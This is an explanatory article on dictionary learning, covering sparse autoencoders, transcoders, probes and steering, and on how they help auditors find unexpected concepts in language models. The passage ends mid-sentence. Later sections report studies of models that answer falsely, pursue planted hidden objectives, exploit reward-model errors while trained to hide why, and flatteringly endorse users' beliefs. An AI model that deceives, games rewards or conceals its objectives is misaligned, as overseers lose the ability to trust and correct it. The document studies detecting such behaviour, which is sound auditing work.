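# Searching trained models for unexpected social and mental-state concepts with learned dictionaries

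## How a dictionary is learned from a model's activations

Dictionary learning breaks the internal activity of a trained neural network into a large number of simpler components, called features, many of which people can recognise and name. One feature may respond to Arabic text, another to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to talk of lying. Researchers choose how many features a dictionary holds, from a few thousand to tens of millions. They apply the technique mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output.

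A learned dictionary is useful for auditing a model because nobody has to supply a list of concepts to train it. Ordinary tests cover what the tester has already thought of, but an auditor can read through a dictionary for concepts of people, minds, emotions or the model itself that nobody planned to test for. How much the auditor can conclude, especially from finding nothing, depends on how the dictionary was learned.

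### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually some thousands long, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Most language models are transformers, and the transformer activation that researchers most often study is the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its result to. Each layer also contains a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, whose units are called neurons.

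Dictionary learning starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The famous illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words: take the embedding of "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built on examples of this kind. If the idea is right, an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum,

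$$x \approx s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + s_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d$ is the direction of one concept and each $s$ is how strongly that concept is present. "Someone is grieving" might have a strength of 3 on one token and 0 on nearly all others.

This is the linear representation hypothesis, which is well supported for some concepts but doubtful as a claim about all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. The usual counterexample is the days of the week. In some models they lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and altering the activation within that plane changes the model's answers to questions about dates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even this case is contested, because correlated one-dimensional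 features compressed into a layer can also form a circle. Still, a dictionary of straight directions can at best split a curved representation into pieces, so an auditor would see those pieces rather than the whole representation.

### Superposition

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor mostly can't identify concepts by examining neurons one at a time. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

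A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If the directions need only be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$, for any small overlap one is willing to accept (*Math for AI safety*, 2026, an introduction for mathematicians).

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a very small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

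This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, with the extra 0.31 coming from the second feature. The network can tolerate such errors as long as few features are present at once, and later steps can filter out the small errors.

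Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed responses do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes also produces mixed responses, without any superposition. Which explanation is right hardly matters to an auditor, because under both of them individual neurons are the wrong units to read and the auditor has to find the directions some other way.

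### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train alongside the finished model. They run the model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few features. It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

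Here $w_i$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation, $b_i$ shifts the point at which the feature starts to respond, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its strength is above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

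There are more features than dimensions, often many times more. Training adjusts all the $w$, $b$, $d$ and $c$ together so as to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths times a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct activations well from dense mixtures that no one could interpret. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high $\lambda$ forces most strengths to zero but loses information, while a low one gives a better reconstruction but uses more features, which are harder to interpret.

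The aim is a small number of active features, but training penalises the sum of their strengths because a penalty on the count provides no useful gradient. If a strength drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the count stays the same while the sum falls. However, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most designs prevent this by holding every direction at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who trained dictionaries for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty, which has the same effect.

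This procedure produces a long list of unnamed features without reference to concepts. The labels come later, usually from a language model given texts on which a feature activates.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small case shows what the penalty does to such a list. Take a layer with two dimensions and a dictionary with three directions, all of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the first stand for "someone is grieving" and the second for "this person is a parent". The third lies between them. Now the model processes a sentence about a bereaved mother and its activation is (1.2, 1.6). The dictionary can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

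$$2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$$

$$1.2 \times (1, 0) + 1.6 \times (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)$$

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the losses differ only in the penalty. The strengths add up to 2.0 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the single feature has the lower loss. Using all three features together doesn't lower it further. If the third feature has strength $a$, the other two must have strengths $1.2 - 0.6a$ and $1.6 - 0.8a$, and the total is $2.8 - 0.4a$. The total falls until $a$ reaches 2, when the other two strengths are zero.

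An encoder can do this. If the grief feature has the pattern (1, −0.75) and no shift, its strength on an activation of pure grief, (1.2, 0), is 1.2. On the sentence about the bereaved mother, its strength is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, even though grief is just as strong there.

Whether training adds the third direction to the dictionary depends on how often grief and parenthood appear together in the text. An entry for the combination lowers the loss by 0.8 times $\lambda$ each time they appear together at these strengths, so it is worth a place in the dictionary only if this happens often. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested a similar case on artificial data, using four true features and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate entry for each. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the rarer feature's entry also included the direction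 of the more common one, whose own entry stopped firing when both were present. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same pressure towards composite features wherever two factors frequently occur together.

A dictionary therefore lists the combinations that keep the loss low on its training text, and these may not be the concepts an auditor is looking for. Someone looking for "grief" might find "bereaved parent", a few other compounds of grief, and a plain "grief" entry that doesn't activate on some text about grief. An entry for "bereaved parent" also doesn't show that the model treats bereaved parents as a unit. The activation is (1.2, 1.6) either way, and training produced the single feature only because it lowered the loss.

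*MetaSAEs* (2026) instead adds a penalty on features that decompose into other features. This produces more elementary features but raises reconstruction error by 9.3%. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) raises a more basic concern. It changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the set of active features did not change correspondingly. This evidence is preliminary, but it counts against treating the features active on a token as a simple list of the concepts present.

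### TopK and BatchTopK

The L1 penalty has the side effect of pulling all positive strengths towards zero. In the same example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and only the third feature is in use, with strength $s$. The loss is $(2 - s)^2 + 0.2s$, which is smallest at $s = 1.9$ and not at the correct value of 2, because lowering the strength slightly from 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

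Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, got rid of the penalty. Their TopK version computes all the strengths, keeps the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W(x - c))$$

The rows of $W$ are the patterns $w_i$, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. Researchers now set the number of active features directly, commonly between 32 and 150, instead of tuning $\lambda$ to get it. This removes the shrinkage, but training still favours features that represent combinations. With $k = 1$, the bereaved mother is still represented by the third feature, now at its full strength of 2, because reconstructing her activation from grief and parenthood would take two features.

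A dictionary can be sparse and accurate without being informative. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would contain no structure to interpret.

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of active features, although some tokens contain far more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch instead. With $n$ tokens in the batch, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. In their test, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. The tokens with the fewest features were mostly the marker that opens a text, which has little content to represent. After training, a token's features should not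 depend on what else is in the batch, so the method switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest strength kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. At the same average number of active features, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Another common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

All of these cut-offs affect what a search can find. With $k$ at 32, a feature that ranks 33rd on a token gets a strength of zero there, so a search could miss a concept that is always present but only faintly.

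### The numbers that describe a dictionary

Papers that release a dictionary usually report several figures, including the number of active features per token, often written L0. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which had up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

Another measure of a dictionary is the share of its features that never fire. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it doesn't fire over a sample of ten million tokens. Features die when they go unused during training, because they then get almost no signal to improve. Dead features can make up most of a large dictionary, and Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by setting the encoder's patterns equal to the decoder's directions at the start of training and adding a second loss that trains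 dead features to reconstruct the part of the activations that the live ones don't capture. A dictionary's stated size can therefore be far larger than the number of features anyone can interpret. Because the definition depends on the sample, a working feature for something that appears once in fifty million tokens would usually count as dead.

Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is:

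$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries reached at least 0.65. What is left over on a given token, $x - \hat{x}$, is the residue. In the example with $\lambda = 0.2$ the SAE rebuilds (1.14, 1.52) and the residue is (0.06, 0.08), a small piece of the same direction. In a real model it can also hold concepts for which the dictionary has no entry. Explained variance won't reveal them if they are rare, because it averages over all the text.

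### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point in the network. A transcoder describes what a part of the network does to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the same encoder, decoder and L1 penalty as in an SAE and changed only the target. The transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and has to predict that MLP's output:

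$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the decoder's sum. A feature's pattern $w_i$ now belongs to the input side and its direction $d_i$ to the output side, so when the pattern is present in the input, the feature adds its direction to the output. The strongest matches for one feature in their GPT-2 transcoder included the word pieces "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and the feature seems to fire on Polish surnames.

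Transcoders make computations easier to trace. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the later feature's pattern, and that overlap is the same for every input. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE. Results on accuracy are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs, but Shi and colleagues report that Google's Gemma Scope project found them less accurate at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

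A search that uses a transcoder can miss concepts, because a transcoder is trained only to predict what the MLP adds to the residual stream. It may learn no feature for a concept that is in the stream but that the MLP does not act on. Crosscoders, a related method, learn one dictionary for several layers or several models at once and are used mainly to compare them.

### Probes, and steering as a test

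The older tool for finding a concept in a model is the probe. A researcher picks a concept, collects texts with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. This is generally the better method when the concept is known in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. This is expected, since the SAE's reconstruction can only lose information. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on a different advantage, which is that a dictionary gives researchers a list of candidate concepts without requiring them to choose one first. A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the concept, because many properties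 of the input can be read even from networks with random weights.

A feature, too, may fire on all the right texts without affecting what the model writes. The usual check is steering, in which the experimenter changes the strength of one feature, calculates how much this changes the decoder's sum, and adds that difference to the activation while the model runs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this with transcoders. In the two-dimensional example, raising the third feature from 2 to 5 means adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Adding only the difference leaves the residue unchanged. If the model then starts to write about bereaved parents, the direction has some influence on behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened their Golden Gate Bridge feature in this way, the model brought the bridge into its answers.

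Barez and colleagues break the test into three parts: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the output, whether the feature alone is enough to produce the concept, and whether it produces anything else. Each part can give misleading results. A large change to the activation may produce values that never occur in normal use. If removing a feature changes nothing, the concept may still affect the output through other features that also represent it. Even if the test succeeds with one direction, the model may represent the concept in other ways.

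## What makes a concept unanticipated

Whether a concept is unanticipated depends on what the auditor expected. Suppose an auditor has a question about a model, such as which concepts are active when it gives a particular response, and lists every concept they would think to test for. A concept is unanticipated, for that auditor and that question, if it belongs to the true answer but is missing from the list, even if the concept itself is ordinary. Peng and colleagues define "unknown" in much the same way. In their example, a researcher knows what surprise is but doesn't know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

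The definition covers three cases that call for different kinds of search. In the first, the auditor knows a concept but does not expect the model to represent it. A probe would show whether it does, if anyone thought to train one. In the second, the auditor assumes that the model represents the concept but is surprised to find it active during a particular output. Discovering this requires looking at what is active while the model produces that output. In the third and hardest case, the concept is a distinction for which the auditor has no ready word. Nobody can collect examples of it in advance, and even a feature that matches it exactly may seem to respond to unrelated things.

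### Black and white, mine and theirs

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed only the moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the enemy discs that it traps in a line. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To test whether it also represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only read along directions, misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes that contained a small neural network reduced the error to 1.7%. These results suggested that the model represented the board, but not as directions.

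In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the probes had used the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

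A little arithmetic explains the first probe's failure. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then the product $m \times p$. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum,

$$a\,m + b\,p + k$$

and no choice of weights makes this positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases give $a + b + k$ and $-a - b + k$, which can both be positive only if $k$ is positive. The two white cases can both be negative only if $k$ is negative.

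Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new reading by steering the network. They changed the owner of a disc by adding a single direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the intervention. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models also track the board.

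In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts coming across the distinction by looking at neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. In the new terms, the description is "their disc on D1, my disc on E2" on every move. An auditor who reads a feature's label in the wrong vocabulary would see something like the first description and might well pass over it.

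"Mine" and "theirs" are everyday words, so this is only a mild case of a missing word. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's, although most people picture the board in black and white. This seems obvious in hindsight, but Nanda reports that two experienced researchers had disagreed beforehand about whether the representation was linear, which is a good reason to list expectations before the search. The same network also encodes which discs the latest move turned over, a familiar concept that nobody expected to find there.

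It is less clear that a dictionary would have found "mine". *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* describes an earlier search for single features that each identify the state of one square. The search found such features for only 33 of the 192 possible states. That test is strict, because several features together might still identify a square's state. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), however, judges SAEs better than linear probes at separating compositional features in Othello-GPT. The example is a good argument for looking inside a model before deciding what to test, but a weak argument for using dictionaries to do so.

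### A conflict feature before a false answer

Templeton and colleagues give an example of a familiar concept in an unexpected role. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although a transformer can't do this. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which in ordinary text is active on phrases such as "a terrible quandary". When they set this feature to twice its maximum strength, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. A language model can be expected to represent dilemmas, since novels are full of them, but Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that the feature would be active here.

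This is weak evidence about why the model gave a false answer. It comes from one prompt, and with up to a few hundred features active on a token, a reader will often find one that fits a given explanation. The steering result shows that strongly amplifying the conflict feature changes the answer, but not what the feature did at its normal strength, when the model still answered falsely. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful reply, and any auditor would have listed honesty in advance. The conflict feature might have been active because the request was impossible to fulfill, so its activity is not evidence that the model was conflicted.

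### When the concept is given in advance

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do badly when the concept is an input to the task and well when it is the output. They were responding to two large evaluations in which SAEs performed poorly, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

In the comparison mentioned earlier, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, using its activation on the last token of each text. Their baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, and their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. To test whether adding SAE probes to the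 five baselines improved results, they picked the method that did best on held-back data for each task and scored it on new texts. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled data either.

The features also generalised poorly. One detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On French translations, the feature scored 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

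Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so in principle each concept had a feature of its own. A language model wrote 144 training texts for each concept and about 72 test texts. For steering, another language model graded the replies from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that fails on any one of them scores badly. These are the averages:

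| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

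The most useful comparison for an auditor is between the two SAE rows. Using the training texts instead of the labels to choose features closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best detection method. So the dictionaries usually contained a suitable feature, but the label was a poor guide to it. Wu and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection test may also have been rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing features with the training texts did not improve steering.

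Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from Gemma Scope. They matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's but were still below prompting's. However, they chose which concepts to test by how well a feature matched them, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a dictionary will have a good feature for whatever concept somebody asks for.

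### When the concept is the answer

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results and think there are ordinary reasons for them. For instance, prompting steers well because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But they point out that the methods that performed better need the concept's name or examples of it in advance.

The position paper then describes tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover the concept. In one, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and had a language model label them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. (Movva is also an author of the position paper.) In another, Lindsey and colleagues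 studied a model writing a rhymed couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and that line ended in "rabbit". Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

Imperfect features do less harm in this kind of work, because a feature that misses half its cases is a bad detector but can still lead a researcher to the right hypothesis. If a feature points to the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, for example, the researcher can mark which headlines are about protest and test the hypothesis without using the feature again.

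The division between known and unknown concepts is less clean than this suggests, and the best evidence against it comes from Kantamneni and colleagues. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, they found a strongly predictive feature that fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the official answers. Many of those answers turned out to be wrong, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of 1,000. Nobody was looking for either problem, but the researchers could also find both with an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations, by examining where it responded most strongly.

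That classifier was trained on texts someone had already sorted into human and AI, or grammatical and ungrammatical. An auditor who wants to know what a model represents about people or minds often has no sorted texts, so fewer methods can compete with a dictionary. A classifier also gives only one direction, while a dictionary can separate several things that contribute to the same result. A small comparison by Templeton and colleagues also favors dictionaries. They computed directions from the same few prompts that had led them to their features, and couldn't interpret any of these directions. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as expected. Difference in means did far better in tests by Wu and colleagues, probably because they used 144 texts per concept.

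### Filtering by keyword

Filtering a dictionary's labels for words such as "emotion" or "belief" returns only concepts the auditor already had words for, so the search becomes a set of tests for known concepts. The filter is an obvious shortcut because a dictionary of millions of features is too long to read.

Both examples show this. Someone worried about false answers would filter for "lying" or "deception" and miss a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas". Someone studying Othello would filter for "black" and "white" and at best find the clumsy description that changes on alternate moves. A keyword can miss even an expected concept if the label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian items with a score of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

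Still, an auditor needs a much less specific expectation to choose a keyword than to design a test. To train a probe for grief, the auditor has to decide what counts as grief. Filtering features by the word "grief" might also return one for relief at a death after a long illness, which the auditor would never have tested for. So filtering can reveal that a familiar concept is unexpectedly present, at least within an area the auditor thought to name.

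A better answer is to select features without using words. In the studies that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers choose features by a criterion, such as being active during an output or predicting an outcome, and read the labels afterwards. Templeton and colleagues found the conflict feature in roughly this way. They did choose a prompt that reliably produced an untruthful reply, but this assumes far less than naming the concept. Peng and colleagues also recommend checking findings afterwards, which guards against false discoveries however the auditor made them. Checking can't recover a concept that the filter removed, so the objection is most serious when a filtered search finds nothing.

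When the auditor has no word for the distinction, selecting features by a criterion may lead them to the right feature, but they still have to recognise what it represents. In Othello-GPT, recognising this required someone to wonder why certain neurons fired on every other move.

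## Finding the relevant features among millions

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live features. One person reading their labels at ten seconds each would need about 17 years of full-time work. An auditor therefore needs a filter that cuts millions of features down to a few dozen, and the features it discards go unread.

### Searching the labels

The fastest way to filter features is to search their labels. An auditor can search by keyword or by meaning. Searching by meaning turns the query and every label into embeddings and returns the closest labels, so "mourning" also finds "grief". Both searches take seconds and cover the whole dictionary, including features that none of the auditor's prompts would activate.

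Searching by meaning depends less on the exact word, but it shares the other weaknesses of keyword filtering. Templeton and colleagues found candidate features by other means and used the labels mostly to see quickly what each one was.

### Contrasting two sets of prompts

The main method was to write a prompt about a concept and see which features fired most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature was for the bridge itself. The next four responded, respectively, to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

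The most active features on a prompt often have to do with punctuation, syntax or single words. Templeton and colleagues therefore used several prompts on the same topic, kept only the features active on all of them, and dropped any that were active on a set of unrelated prompts.

Requiring a feature to fire on every prompt can exclude relevant features. A feature that fires on 90% of the texts containing its concept has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of firing on all of ten such prompts. Ranking features by the difference between their average strengths on the two sets is less strict, but it includes more features that differ for uninteresting reasons.

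Contrasting two sets of text can work very well when they differ in the concept being sought. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted hidden objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's epicycles. It trained a new dictionary on what a shared dictionary had left unexplained, then ranked the new features by how much more active they were on transcripts showing the objective than on controls. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the method started from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing the objective, so the auditor had to know where to find that behavior.

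The choice of which tokens to measure features on also matters. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared answers in which a model hid an objective with answers in which it admitted to one, and found a difference only when it measured features on the response alone. The resulting features were partly a product of the model's training and partly ordinary language patterns that training had amplified, so a feature that differs between the two sets of answers does not necessarily represent a concept related to concealment.

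Comparing two sets of conversations finds concepts that vary with a difference the auditor can write into the prompts, but it misses any concept equally present in both sets. For example, if a model represented its own role as an assistant equally in every conversation, the comparison would cancel that feature out.

### Tracing back from an output

An auditor who starts from something the model wrote can ask which features contributed to it. Removing every active feature in turn and rerunning the model is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effect by attribution. They choose two possible next tokens and take the difference between the scores the model gives them. They then compute the gradient $g$ of this difference, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise it fastest. In the notation used earlier, the attribution of feature $i$ is

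$$f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

A feature with strength 10 whose direction hardly affects the score difference ($g \cdot d_i = 0.01$) gets an attribution of 0.1. A feature with strength 2 and $g \cdot d_i = 0.6$ gets 1.2, so it ranks higher by attribution but lower by strength.

Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. The two features with the highest attribution were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. When they ranked features by average activation strength instead, leaving out those for the start of the text, the feature for wanting to be alone also came first, but the next two fired on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word "alone".

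The gap was wider on a multi-step question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California contributed to the answer "Sacramento", but they were only the 70th and 97th most active on the prompt. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, attribution mostly identified features for the input or output words.

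In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, extended the method from single words to whole replies. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as a side effect, behaved badly in other ways. They collected 35 pairs of replies, one bad and one good, from prompts that sometimes led to each. For each feature, they estimated how much it had raised the probability of the bad reply relative to the good one, and kept the top 100. On average, steering with these features one at a time changed the model's behaviour more than steering with the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one.

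Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first both times. Amplifying it increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most strongly activated this feature as long-form political argument, so a search of the labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would have missed it. They named the feature "provocative" after seeing the effects of steering with it.

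Attribution is still an estimate based on small changes, so it can fail when the real effect levels off. Like removal, it can understate a concept that several features represent. It also needs an output to start from, and a concept that the model represents but doesn't use in that output scores near zero. Attribution therefore works well for explaining a reply but poorly for cataloguing what a model represents.

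### Following a transcoder graph

Attribution to a single layer's features leaves out the steps before and after that layer. Transcoders let an auditor trace the computation from input to output. *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the output of several later layers, and traced the computation through this replacement model. Each prompt produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its links show how much each feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. An auditor starts at the output token and follows the strongest links backwards.

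Circuit tracing can reveal an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models and described the graphs as only partly revealing the steps a model takes. Each graph covers one prompt and describes a replacement model that imperfectly approximates the original. Like any search based on transcoders, circuit tracing can also miss concepts that the MLPs don't act on.

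### Looking at neighbouring directions

Once an auditor has found one relevant feature, the features with the closest directions often represent related concepts. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Templeton and colleagues examined the features near one for inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a region related to balancing tradeoffs and, close to it, another related to opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were further away. An auditor who started with legal conflict could therefore find the feature for guilt without having thought to search for it.

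Searching a feature's neighbours also helps when a dictionary splits a concept into several features. One San Francisco feature in the one-million-feature dictionary corresponded to two features in the four-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Someone who finds one of the eleven can look for the other ten among its neighbours.

Searching the neighbours of known features will miss any concept far from everything the auditor has already found. Neighbouring features may also differ in meaning, so the auditor still has to check each one against the texts on which it fires.

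### The blind auditing game

In the best-known test of such searches on a realistic problem, Anthropic gave four teams of its own researchers a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*).

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are separate networks that learn to imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's replies during training. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. This was good evidence that the model had learned the general objective, since the 52 behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly.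 The organisers also trained the model never to reveal why it behaved this way.

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. They had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The team then had to explain what caused that behaviour and list all the model's other behaviours that had the same cause.

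Three teams succeeded. The fastest needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and got there with an SAE:

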